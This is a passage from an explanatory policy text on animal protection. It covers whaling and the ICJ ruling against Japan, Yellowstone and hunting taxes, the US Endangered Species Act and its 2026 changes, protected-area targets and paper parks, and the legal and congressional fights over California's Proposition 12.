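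Australia instead sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled by twelve to four that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as whaling "for purposes of scientific research", and they ordered Japan to revoke its permits. They accepted that the programme involved science in a broad sense but found that its design did not fit its stated aims. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, yet it kept the same research goals even though it was catching far fewer. It could also point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme.

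The judgment was a clear but narrow win. Japan skipped one season of Antarctic whaling, then returned with a redesigned programme and a quota of 333 minke whales. It also said it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction in disputes over marine life. The ruling did not affect Norway, which announced the next day that its quota would stay at 1,286, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway Keeps Whaling Quota, Environmentalists React* (2014).

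### Japan's exit

In September 2018 the IWC voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to bring back commercial whaling. Japan announced in December that it would leave the IWC, and by July 2019 its ships were hunting commercially in its own waters. Its main fleet caught 223 whales that first season from a quota of 232, according to SBS.

Whales may be better off since Japan left the IWC. Only members can use the research clause, so by leaving, Japan gave up the Antarctic hunt that campaigners had fought for thirty years. It had been killing roughly 600 whales a year for research. In 2025 it killed 326 commercially, according to the Government of Japan's *Japan’s Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025*. Japan still calculates its catch limits with the method the IWC's scientists developed, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that each limit is below 1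 per cent of the estimated population.

Japan also lost its vote in the Commission. In 2024 the Commission passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 to 12, and Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Outsiders can still embarrass Japan, but some who do so have other motives. In July 2026, People's Daily's *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* attacked Japan's "illegal whaling" shortly after Japan's prime minister had promised support to island states. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party of China, and China is Japan's main regional rival.

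### Whaling in 2026

The three whaling countries, Norway, Japan and Iceland, now all catch fewer whales than their own quotas allow. Norwegian crews killed 418 minke whales in 2026 against a quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). Japan caught 326 whales in 2025 (143 Bryde's, 88 minke, 60 fin and 35 sei) and was allowed more than 400. Its limit for 2026 is 412, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. Iceland resumed whaling after a two-year pause and took 93 fin whales out of a possible 150. Bad weather kept its ships in harbour for about 25 days, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026), but weather can't explain why Norway used only a quarter of its quota. Indigenous communities, which hunt whales for food under a separate IWC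 exemption, took 369 in 2023.

Iceland may be the next to stop. *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026) reports that the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently. Only one company, Hvalur, still operates, with about 150 workers in the season. In a poll, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, isn't worried, because parliament has discussed such bills before and "every time it ended in nothing".

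Some whales have recovered well. About 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to their Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Whalers had left only a few hundred off eastern Australia by the early 1960s. Fin whales in the North Pacific have also increased since commercial hunting of them there stopped in 1976. This finding comes from the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran Japan's research whaling and has an interest in finding plenty of whales, though a scientific journal published the survey.

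The IWC had banned the hunting of southern humpbacks in 1963 and of North Pacific fin whales in the 1970s, before the moratorium vote at Brighton. Perry's claim that the moratorium "literally saved the great whales from extinction" therefore gives it too much credit, at least for these two populations. The moratorium kept commercial hunters from coming back as the numbers rose, until Japan left the IWC and added fin whales to its catch in 2024.

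Other populations are still far from recovery. A Japanese survey of part of the Southern Ocean in 2025–26 recorded 1,234 sightings of humpbacks but only 48 of blue whales, the species whalers hunted first.

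## Protected areas and endangered species law

Whales mainly needed people to stop killing them, but most land animals also need somewhere to live, usually on land that people want for other uses. Since the 19th century, governments have set aside parks and reserves, which now cover more than a sixth of the world's land. In 1973 the United States Congress went further and passed the Endangered Species Act, which protects a rare species wherever it lives, even on the site of a planned dam. The parks have lasted partly because most of them occupy land that few people wanted. The act has interfered with people's plans, and its opponents have spent decades trying to weaken it.

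### Yellowstone and the railway

On 1 March 1872 President Ulysses Grant signed the law that created Yellowstone, usually counted as the world's first national park. It covered more than two million acres of geysers, canyons and forest, mostly in what is now Wyoming. Some of the pressure for the park came from the Northern Pacific railway, which was building a line to the north of the area and whose financier, Jay Cooke, wanted passengers. Cooke's firm sponsored lectures by Nathaniel Langford, who had explored Yellowstone in 1870, and helped the painter Thomas Moran join a government survey the next year. In October 1871 one of Cooke's agents wrote to the survey's leader, the geologist Ferdinand Hayden, suggesting that he ask Congress to reserve the geysers as a public park for ever, and Hayden did so.

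The railway supported the park for commercial reasons, since a park would stop settlers from fencing off the geysers and charging admission, and the railway would be well placed to bring the tourists. Hayden also assured Congress that the park would cost nothing, because the land was too high and cold to farm and unlikely to contain valuable minerals. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 115 votes to 65.

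Wildlife was an afterthought in the law that created Yellowstone. The law forbade the "wanton destruction" of fish and game, but Congress provided no money for staff, and the first superintendent, Nathaniel Langford, worked without pay. Hunters killed elk in the park by the thousand. The army took over in 1886, and in March 1894 soldiers caught a poacher named Edgar Howell among the bison he had killed. They could only expel him from the park, because the law set no penalty. The magazine *Forest and Stream* publicized the case, and within two months Congress had made poaching in the park punishable by fines and prison. By 1902 only about two dozen wild bison were left in the park.

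### Hunters and the tax on guns

The magazine's editor, George Bird Grinnell, was a hunter. In 1887 he and Theodore Roosevelt had founded the Boone and Crockett Club for men who shot big game, and the club lobbied to protect Yellowstone. Its members wanted plenty of animals left to hunt, and their main enemies were commercial hunters who killed for meat and hides.

Hunters later gave wildlife agencies a steady income. Under the Pittman-Robertson Act of 1937, the federal government gives states the revenue from a tax on guns and ammunition to spend on wildlife work. The tax is 11 per cent on rifles, shotguns and ammunition and 10 per cent on handguns, and has recently raised around a billion dollars a year. The government divides half of the main fund among states according to their land area and half according to their number of licensed hunters. To qualify, a state must reserve its hunting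 licence fees for its wildlife agency, which makes it harder for legislators to spend them on roads or schools.

The animals people like to hunt have done very well. The United States had perhaps half a million white-tailed deer in 1900 and has about 30 million now. Predators that competed with hunters did badly for a long time. Park staff killed Yellowstone's last known wolves in 1926, and the government did not reintroduce wolves until 1995.

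Hunters and animal advocates now often oppose each other. Twenty-four states have written a right to hunt and fish into their constitutions, according to the campaign group In Defense of Animals in *WATCH the Victory! Animals Win Big as Voters Reject Cruelty & Congress Changes*. In November 2026, Colorado became the second state where voters rejected such an amendment, after Arizona in 2010.

### The Endangered Species Act of 1973

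The Endangered Species Act passed the Senate by 92 votes to 0, and the House approved the final text by 355 to 4. Members had eagles, whales and grizzly bears in mind, and few seem to have noticed how much the text could stop. Developers and dam builders, who might have warned them, hardly fought it. Britain's early animal laws passed when opponents stayed at home, whereas most of the Act's potential opponents had not yet realised that it threatened their interests.

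Under the Endangered Species Act, government biologists list species as "endangered" or the less urgent "threatened", and anyone may petition them to add one. Federal agencies must consult the wildlife agencies before they act, and may not carry out, fund or license anything likely to jeopardize a listed species or destroy its critical habitat, the areas the government has identified as essential to it. A separate rule forbids anyone, including private landowners, from "taking" an endangered animal. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) explains that "take" covers harming as well as hunting, trapping or killing, and that for decades the government treated destroying habitat as a form of harm.

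Congress also let private citizens enforce the Endangered Species Act. Anyone may give sixty days' notice and then sue a person or agency that breaks it, and courts can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Martin's Act of 1822 had let any bystander prosecute a carter, and this law extended the idea to suits against the government. Campaign groups have used it heavily. In 2011 the Center for Biological Diversity and WildEarth Guardians settled lawsuits over delayed decisions, and the government agreed to decide by 2018 whether to protect 757 species.

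A citizen still needs *legal standing*, the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two campaigners objected to American aid for projects abroad that threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards. They had visited the areas and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, because plaintiffs must show an imminent injury to themselves. Advocates therefore go to court over their own lost chance to see an animal, and the animal's suffering doesn't count. (Suits in an animal's own name try to avoid this.)

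### The snail darter case

In August 1973 a zoologist named David Etnier found an unfamiliar fish, about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, was building the Tellico Dam downstream, which would flood the fish's only known habitat. The government listed the fish, named the snail darter, as endangered in 1975. Hiram Hill, a law student, sued with his professor, Zygmunt Plater, and other opponents of the dam, many of whom had fought it for years to protect the river and its farms.

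TVA pointed out that Congress had continued to fund the dam after it learned about the fish. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against TVA, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that it might seem odd for such a small fish to halt a nearly finished dam that had cost more than $100 million, but he wrote that Congress had intended to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

Congress then created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", which can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. It consists of six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected states. At least five members must agree that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of saving the species. The committee considered the Tellico Dam first and unanimously refused to exempt it, because the dam would not repay even the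 cost of finishing it.

The local congressman, John Duncan, bypassed the refusal in 1979 by adding an exemption for the dam to a spending bill, in under a minute and before a nearly empty House. The Senate eventually accepted it 48 to 44, and TVA closed the dam's gates that November. The fish survived in other rivers, where biologists had moved some and later found more populations, and the government took it off the list in 2022. In 2025, biologists concluded from its DNA and anatomy that it had never been a separate species, though Plater disputes this.

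The case shows that a court can give a few people a lot of leverage and that a legislature can easily take it away. But Congress left the general ban in place, and over the next 46 years the committee granted only two exemptions. One, in 1992, covered 13 timber sales in northern spotted owl forests, and the government never used it.

### Whether the Act has worked

*Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026) reports that only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed under the Endangered Species Act since 1973 have gone extinct. Grist cites an estimate that federal protection saved nearly 300 American species. Both numbers need some care because Bittel was writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which sues to enforce the Act, and the estimate comes from a model built mostly by employees of another such group. The estimate also depends on a guess about what would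 have happened without the law.

Critics of the Act judge it by recoveries, and only about 3 per cent of listed species have recovered enough to leave the list. This is a harsh test, because species often have few members and little habitat left when they gain protection, but the low rate suggests that the Act is better at preventing extinction than at restoring abundance.

The Act can also give landowners a reason to get rid of a rare animal's habitat before one arrives, because protecting the animal is at their expense. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied this in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. In 2003 they reported that owners close to woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, than owners further away.

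### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has narrowed the Act mostly by rewriting the regulations that interpret it. In April 2025 it proposed dropping the definition of "harm" that included damage to habitat, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 1995. The final rule came in July 2026 and took effect on 14 September, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition*. On the same day, the head of the Fish and Wildlife Service told staff that a prohibited "take" must be deliberately aimed at a particular animal, according to Reuters' *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections* (2026). Bittel compares spearing the last few fish of a species with bulldozing their pond. Both wipe out the species, but under the new reading only the first would clearly be a "take". Federal agencies must still consult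 before they approve a project that threatens a listed species.

Under a second July rule, species newly listed as threatened no longer receive full protection automatically. The government had dropped this automatic protection in 2019 and restored it in 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions*. The Interior Department argues in *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* that the default was burdensome and that recovery depends on states and working landowners. The woodpecker study gives this argument some support, but the rule doesn't reward landowners for keeping a species on their land.

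The exemption committee also returned on 31 March 2026, when it unanimously exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, its first exemption in more than three decades. The animals at risk include Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and has about fifty members left. Under the Act, the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for this one while the war with Iran was driving up energy prices. Earthjustice, which is suing over the exemption, objects that Hegseth identified no actual conflict between wildlife protection and drilling. He based his finding on the risk that citizen suits to enforce the Act might one day lead a court to halt production.

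The blogger Mike-DefendAnimals (2026) explains in *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* that on 23 November a judge dismissed one challenge to the exemption because it belonged in an appeals court. The judge did not decide whether the exemption was lawful. Oil companies must still follow the protective measures in existing federal consultation documents.

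The administration's opponents include some Republicans. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would block Trump ESA rule* that Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania sponsored a bill to block the "harm" rule. Twenty states and Washington, D.C., have sued, and former heads of the wildlife agencies from both parties condemned the changes in a letter, which Price (2026) describes in *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*.

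A future president could reverse regulations, but Congress has now voted to change the Act itself. The House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026, after the Senate approved it in November. *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws* (Brown, 2026) reports that Trump has indicated he will sign it. The bill mainly aims to speed up permits for energy projects, including wind and solar. As introduced, it also set deadlines for wildlife consultations, let states take them over, and changed the rules for listing species and going to court, according to the contents of the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

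Advocates disagree about how much damage the bill will do. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, argued that the original version "effectively repeals" the Endangered Species Act and would stop the government from tightening a project's permits, whatever happened later. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), scholars of environmental law told senators that a long amendment had left the harmful parts essentially intact. More than 200 conservation groups opposed the bill, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Hundreds of Organizations Oppose Endangered Species Attacks in Permitting Legislation* (2026). But the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Fact Sheet* calls it a net positive for endangered species. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, was one of its sponsors, and 46 Democrats voted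 for it in the House. Many of its supporters wanted cleaner energy and accepted weaker wildlife law to get it.

### Thirty per cent by 2030

In December 2022 nearly every country agreed to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its sea by 2030. The United States is not a party to the underlying treaty. The *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from the UN Environment Programme's monitoring centre and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, put coverage at 17.6 per cent of land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of the sea. These figures include some areas that conserve wildlife in practice but are not formal parks.

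The protected share of the sea can rise quickly because one government may control an enormous area. In June 2025 French Polynesia announced a protected area of about 4.8 million square kilometres, or 1.3 per cent of the world's ocean. Most of the high seas, which belong to no country, remain outside any protected area. A treaty that took effect in January 2026 gives governments a way to create reserves there.

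Raising the share of land that is protected is harder, since most land already has an owner or a user. Governments can get closer to the target cheaply by choosing places with few owners or users.

### The preference for cheap land

Hayden promised that Yellowstone was useless for farming, a description that fits many parks. In *High and Far* (2009), the ecologist Lucas Joppa and the economist Alexander Pfaff compared protected and unprotected land in each of 147 countries on elevation, slope, distance from roads and cities, and suitability for farming. In a large majority of countries, protected land was higher, steeper and more remote. The bias was stronger for strictly protected areas than for those that allowed more human use.

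Parks look more effective than they are when they protect land that nobody would have cleared anyway, such as a glacier. In a 2011 study, Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with unprotected land of similar height, slope and remoteness. Protection still reduced the loss of natural cover in 75 per cent of the countries studied, but controlling for these differences cut the estimated benefit by half or more in about 80 per cent of the countries.

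Later parks followed the same pattern. In 2018 Oscar Venter and colleagues found that the areas governments had protected between 2004 and 2014 avoided good farmland and did not favour places with many threatened species. The expansion brought 85 more threatened vertebrate species into protected areas. The team calculated that governments could have covered more than 2,500 for the same cost.

Some of this bias may be sensible. Remote land is cheap, so a fixed budget buys more of it, and it often still has large animals that have vanished elsewhere. It may also be harder to protect later, once roads reach it. Yellowstone was remote in 1872 and now gets more than four million visits a year. Still, the amount of protected land mostly measures how much land people were willing to give up when it was worth little to them, and is much weaker evidence of what they would sacrifice for animals on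 land they wanted.

### Paper parks

Conservationists call protected areas that exist only in law "paper parks". Yellowstone was nearly one in its first years, when it had an unpaid superintendent and no penalty for poaching. A government can announce a park in a day and win praise for it, but it has to pay rangers every year.

In 2018 the marine biologist Manuel Dureuil and colleagues studied 727 marine protected areas in European seas and found commercial trawlers, which drag nets through the water or along the seabed, working in 59 per cent of them. Trawling was on average at least 1.4 times as intense inside the protected areas as outside. Fishing fleets go where the fish are, and protected status didn't keep them out of these areas.

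Paper parks occur on land too. A 2019 study by Jonas Geldmann and colleagues used 15 years of satellite and census data on farming, population and night-time lights to compare more than 12,000 protected areas with similar unprotected land. On average, human pressure had grown no more slowly inside the protected areas than outside. Protected areas with enough staff can do much better. A 2017 study of marine reserves by David Gill and colleagues found that fish populations benefited nearly three times as much in reserves with enough staff as in those without.

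### People evicted for parks

Legislators often thought land was empty when people were living or hunting on it. A band of Shoshone known as the Sheep Eaters lived in the Yellowstone mountains, and several other peoples hunted there. By the end of the 1870s the authorities had moved the Sheep Eaters to reservations. The park's second superintendent, Philetus Norris, reassured tourists by falsely claiming that Indians were afraid of the geysers.

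Colonial governments and their successors also evicted people from land set aside for wildlife elsewhere. British officials moved the Maasai out of the Serengeti in 1959, and in 1991 Uganda evicted the Batwa, who had lived by hunting and gathering, from forests it was protecting for mountain gorillas. Nobody knows how many people were evicted in total. The sociologist Charles Geisler's estimates for Africa range from 900,000 to 14.4 million, mainly because few governments kept count.

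Legislators kept protected areas off good farmland to spare its owners, but they were much less careful with people who had no title deeds. The burden of protecting animals fell heavily on people with little power to object, as it had under Britain's early cruelty laws. Under the 30 per cent target, governments must now respect the rights of indigenous peoples, but Tanzania was still moving Maasai out of the Ngorongoro area in 2024.

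### Safe species and dead animals

Conservation protects species and places, and an individual animal matters mostly as a member of its population, so a policy can succeed even when many animals die. Yellowstone's bison recovered from two dozen to about six thousand. In the winter of 2022–23, hunters and officials killed or removed roughly a quarter of them, mainly because Montana's ranchers feared that bison leaving the park would infect their cattle with brucellosis.

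Protecting one species sometimes means killing members of another. The larger barred owl is displacing the northern spotted owl, and in 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. The two owls can presumably suffer equally, but only the spotted owl is rare. Many animal advocates opposed the plan, while some conservation groups backed it.

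A species can also be safe from extinction while very few of its members live freely. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild California condor, and the whole species, 27 birds at first, lived in captivity for several years. Captive breeding has since returned condors to the wild, so the policy succeeded by its own standard.

Total weight gives a better idea of how much room people have left for wild animals. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the total weight of the world's mammals.

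| Group | Mass in million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Livestock and other domestic mammals | 630 |

Wild land mammals make up about 2 per cent of the total weight of all mammals, roughly as much as the world's domestic dogs. The estimates for wild species are rough, because researchers had good counts for only some of them and inferred the rest from body size, range and similar traits. Even so, these errors are far too small to explain why the wild share is so low.

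Laws that prevent extinction hardly affect these totals, because a rare species can survive with a few thousand members, and most species never become rare enough to be listed as endangered. White-tailed deer, which American hunters have paid to keep plentiful, make up about a tenth of the mass of all wild land mammals. Greenspoon's team estimated in a later study that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, more than three times as much as now, and whales account for much of the loss since then.

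## California's Proposition 12 and the attempts to overturn it

Parks and endangered species laws don't protect farm animals, and American cruelty laws barely do. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food, and most states exempt customary farming practices. In November 2018 Californians voted for Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals confined in very small spaces, even if the farm is in another state. The pork industry has fought the law in court and in Congress but had not overturned it by early December 2026, partly because some pig farmers now earn more under it.

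### What the law requires

On many American pig farms, a sow spends most of her pregnancy in a gestation crate, a metal stall about two feet wide and seven feet long. She can stand up and lie down but can't turn around. A hen in a standard battery cage has about 67 square inches of space, less than the area of a sheet of letter paper. Farmers who want to sell in California have to give their animals more room.

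| Animal | Minimum floor space | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Calves raised for veal | 43 square feet | 2020 |
| Egg-laying hens | 1 square foot | 2020 |
| Egg-laying hens | cage-free housing with 1 to 1.5 square feet | 2022 |
| Breeding pigs | 24 square feet | 2022, but fully enforced only from 2024 |

The law also forbids confinement that prevents an animal from "lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs, or turning around freely", as quoted in the campaign appeal *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. Farmers may still crate a sow during the five days before her due date and while she is nursing.

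The pork rule covers uncooked cuts such as chops and bacon, but not sausages or the ham in a sandwich. It requires more space for breeding sows but not for their piglets, which supply nearly all the meat. The law also gives no extra space to chickens raised for meat, of which Americans eat about nine billion a year.

California imports more than 99 per cent of its pork, so almost all the sows affected live in other states. California cannot fine a farmer in Iowa for using crates, so the law makes it a crime for a business in California to knowingly sell the meat, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail. Shops and distributors therefore need suppliers with a certificate of compliance, and farmers who want one must let certifiers inspect their barns.

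This only works because California is a big market. Its roughly 39 million people eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork, according to the pork producers who later sued. If Wyoming had passed the same law, most producers would have stopped selling there. *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from the Center for Humane Economy, which defends the law, puts California and Massachusetts together at only 6 per cent of the market. The lower figure may leave out products the law doesn't cover. The producers also had a motive to make the burden look large, and the campaigners had a motive to make it look small.

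### Proposition 2 and the choice of the ballot

Before Proposition 12, California voters had passed Proposition 2 in 2008 with about 63 per cent of the vote. It required farmers in the state to give hens, veal calves and pregnant pigs room to turn around and stretch their limbs, but did not specify how much. Because it did not apply to imports, California egg farmers faced higher costs than out-of-state competitors, who could still sell eggs from caged hens there. In 2010 the legislature extended the rule to all whole eggs sold in the state, partly to protect California farmers. Proposition 12 extended the restriction on sales to pork and veal and specified how much space the animals must have.

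Animal campaigners in the United States have often taken farm reforms to the ballot. Legislatures usually send such bills to their agriculture committees, whose members tend to come from farming districts, and a committee can kill a bill without a public vote. In about half the states, citizens can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a law on the ballot. Proposition 12 needed 365,880 signatures. California's legislature can't repeal a law passed this way without voters' approval, unless the law itself allows it.

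Voters banned gestation crates in Florida in 2002 and in Arizona in 2006. In 2016, Massachusetts voters passed Question 3, a sales ban much like California's, with 78 per cent of the vote. But Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina, the three states with the most pigs, don't let citizens put laws on the ballot. In 2012, Iowa's legislature also made it a crime to lie to get a job on a farm, which is how undercover investigators usually get in. A sales ban in California could help pigs in these states, where local campaigns were unlikely to succeed.

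It also meant that few of the voters were pig farmers. Egg producers and their allies had spent nearly $9 million fighting Proposition 2, but opponents of Proposition 12 raised less than a tenth as much as its supporters. Voters took on some of the cost as shoppers, though few could have known how much it would be.

### Critics inside the animal movement

Some animal advocates opposed Proposition 12 in 2018, including People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and the Humane Farming Association, which campaigned against it. The campaign for Proposition 2 had led voters to expect cage-free hens by 2015, but many farmers had instead moved their hens to larger cages. The critics complained that the new measure would allow cages until 2022. Even after that, a hen in a barn with thousands of others might have only one square foot of floor, a figure taken from the egg industry's own guidelines.

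The Humane Society of the United States, which led the campaign for the measure, replied that Proposition 2 had failed because it was vague. A farmer could argue about whether a hen had room to spread her wings, but not about the size of a cage. It added that the sales ban would help many more animals than a stricter rule that applied only to California farms.

The critics were right that the standards are low. A breeding pig can weigh more than 400 pounds, and the law requires only 24 square feet for it, a space of four feet by six. But the ballot had no stricter measure, and defeating this one would have left hens in cages for longer. The reply about vagueness has also held up fairly well, since later disputes have been about whether California may impose the standards and hardly at all about what they mean.

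### *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*

The National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main lobby group, and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued in 2019. They relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. Under it, a state may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts usually apply it to states that favour their own businesses. The producers conceded that Proposition 12 did not do this, because it treats farmers in California and Iowa alike.

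The challengers made two other arguments. The first was that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected this as a general rule in their May 2023 decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, noted that many ordinary state laws affect how companies behave elsewhere.

The producers based their second argument on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Court said that a law may be invalid if its burden on trade between states is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They estimated that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig by 9.2 per cent. They said California gained little more than its voters' moral satisfaction about pigs in other states. The justices had to decide whether courts could weigh that benefit against the economic burden and whether the producers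 had alleged a large enough burden on trade.

| Justices | Can courts weigh the costs and benefits? | Did the producers describe a large enough burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | The law stands |
| Barrett | No | Yes | The law stands |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | The law stands |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | The case continues |

A majority of justices sided with the producers on each question, six to three on the first and five to four on the second. The producers still lost the case five to four, because a justice had to agree with them on both questions to rule in their favor, and only four did.

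Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution does not address "the type of pork chops California merchants may sell", and that voters are better placed than judges to weigh financial costs against moral concerns. But his view that judges can't weigh the two at all had only three votes. The Court also ruled on the producers' allegations before any trial, so it never examined evidence about costs or the pigs. A state with a similar law could still lose to challengers who describe the burden more persuasively.

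No attempt to overturn Proposition 12 has succeeded so far. In June 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear another challenge, from pork producers in Iowa. The Center for a Humane Economy counts 23 court defeats for the pork council and its allies over this and similar laws.

### Effects on prices and housing

Economists at the University of California, Davis, predicted in 2021 that the law would raise the price of the pork it covers by about 8 per cent. But economists at the US Department of Agriculture studied shop prices from July 2023, when the pork rule began to take effect, to early 2024, and found that prices for covered cuts had risen by about 20 per cent on average. Bacon prices rose by 16 per cent and loin prices by 41 per cent. California's share of the country's fresh pork sales fell from around 10 per cent to less than 8 per cent.

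Figures from those months probably overstate the lasting effect, because they include the changeover, when few farms had certificates. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk found that California egg prices similarly rose by about a third at first after earlier rules took effect in 2015, but the increase later shrank to about 9 per cent. They also estimated that by mid-2016 the state had 35 per cent fewer hens than it would have had without the rules. Price increases like these hurt poorer households most, because they spend a larger share of their income on food.

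The share of American laying hens in cage-free barns rose from about 18 per cent in 2018 to around 40 per cent in 2024. Proposition 12 was only one cause of this increase. Several other states passed similar laws, and many food companies had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. But companies can easily postpone such promises, and the law gave egg producers a fixed date and a guaranteed market.

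Progress for pigs is harder to measure. In 2021 Rabobank, a bank that lends to farmers, estimated that only 4 per cent of American pig operations met California's standard. The Center for a Humane Economy says that more than 45 per cent of American pork now comes from farms without gestation crates, seven times what California and Massachusetts need. This figure almost certainly includes farms that would fail a Californian inspection, since many producers who keep sows in groups still crate them for several weeks after insemination. Buyers also still pay extra for compliant pork, which would be hard to explain if it were so plentiful.

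### The federal suit over eggs

After the ruling in *Ross*, Congress could still override Proposition 12, because under the Constitution a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Gorsuch noted this power but said that pork producers had not yet persuaded Congress to use it.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, blaming them for high prices. It argued that Congress had already overridden such rules with the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970, which stops states from setting their own standards for the quality or condition of eggs.

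The argument about prices was a weak explanation for the recent surge. The average American price reached a record $6.23 a dozen in March 2025, after bird flu had killed tens of millions of hens, and California's rules had already been in force for years. The legal argument is harder to judge. Proposition 12 regulates how hens are housed, and an egg from a caged hen may be identical to any other. But California itself defended its 2010 egg law as a protection against salmonella, which sounds much more like a rule about the condition of eggs.

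The suit had not overturned Proposition 12 by August 2026, when Millstein (2026) wrote in *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives* that the law had survived attacks from the administration, Congress and the pork industry.

### The "Save Our Bacon" provision

The main threat to the pork rules is new federal legislation that would override them. Pacelle points out in *Senate Farm Bill Failure Probably Dooms Effort to Block Prop 12* that attempts to add such a measure to the farm bill, the large package that sets American farm and food policy, failed in 2014 and 2018. In July 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from setting animal housing standards for meat from farms in other states. It would undo most of the pork rules in both California and Massachusetts.

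Bryan Humphreys, who heads the pork council, argues in *On Prop 12, read the arguments with eyes wide open* that the question for the Senate is whether California's standards should in effect govern farms across the country. Farmers in Iowa had no vote on Proposition 12. They can refuse to sell to California, but they would lose a large market. Other majorities could use the same leverage for purposes that animal advocates would hate. In *Ross*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked what would happen if a state banned fruit picked by immigrants without legal status.

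The bill's wording could also affect state rules well beyond animal welfare, according to *H.R.4673, the “Save Our Bacon Act,” Could Jeopardize Hundreds of State Regulations* (2025), from Harvard Law School's Animal Law & Policy Program. A policy specialist at the Center for Biological Diversity, quoted in Grist (2026), wondered how it would affect state limits on pesticides. This breadth helped opponents recruit people who cared more about states' powers than about animal welfare. Davis Vanguard's *Democrats Push Back against Save Our Bacon Act* (2025) reports that 182 House Democrats, almost 90 per cent of the total, signed a letter against the bill. The signatories said they did not have to agree with every state's rules to defend a state's right to make them.

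The bill had only 32 sponsors and cosponsors across both chambers by Pacelle's count, so it had little chance of passing alone. Glenn Thompson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, put nearly identical language into the farm bill as Section 12006. Members who wanted the rest of the farm bill had to accept that section too, much as Congress had accepted an exemption for the Tellico Dam in a spending bill. The House passed the farm bill by 224 votes to 200 on 30 April 2026, according to Amundson and Block (2026). Three Republicans "broke ranks", according to Humane World Action Fund's *A timeline and explainer for Prop 12, Massachusetts Question 3* (2026).

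The Senate was harder because a farm bill needs 60 of its 100 votes, and therefore some Democrats. John Boozman, the Republican who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, left the provision out of his draft because, he said, Republicans were ready to vote for it but Democrats weren't (KXEL, *Boozman defends excluding Prop 12 from farm bill*, 2026). Some Republicans were also wavering, and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas withdrew his support (Chipman, *Marshall pulls support for bill to end California's Prop 12*).

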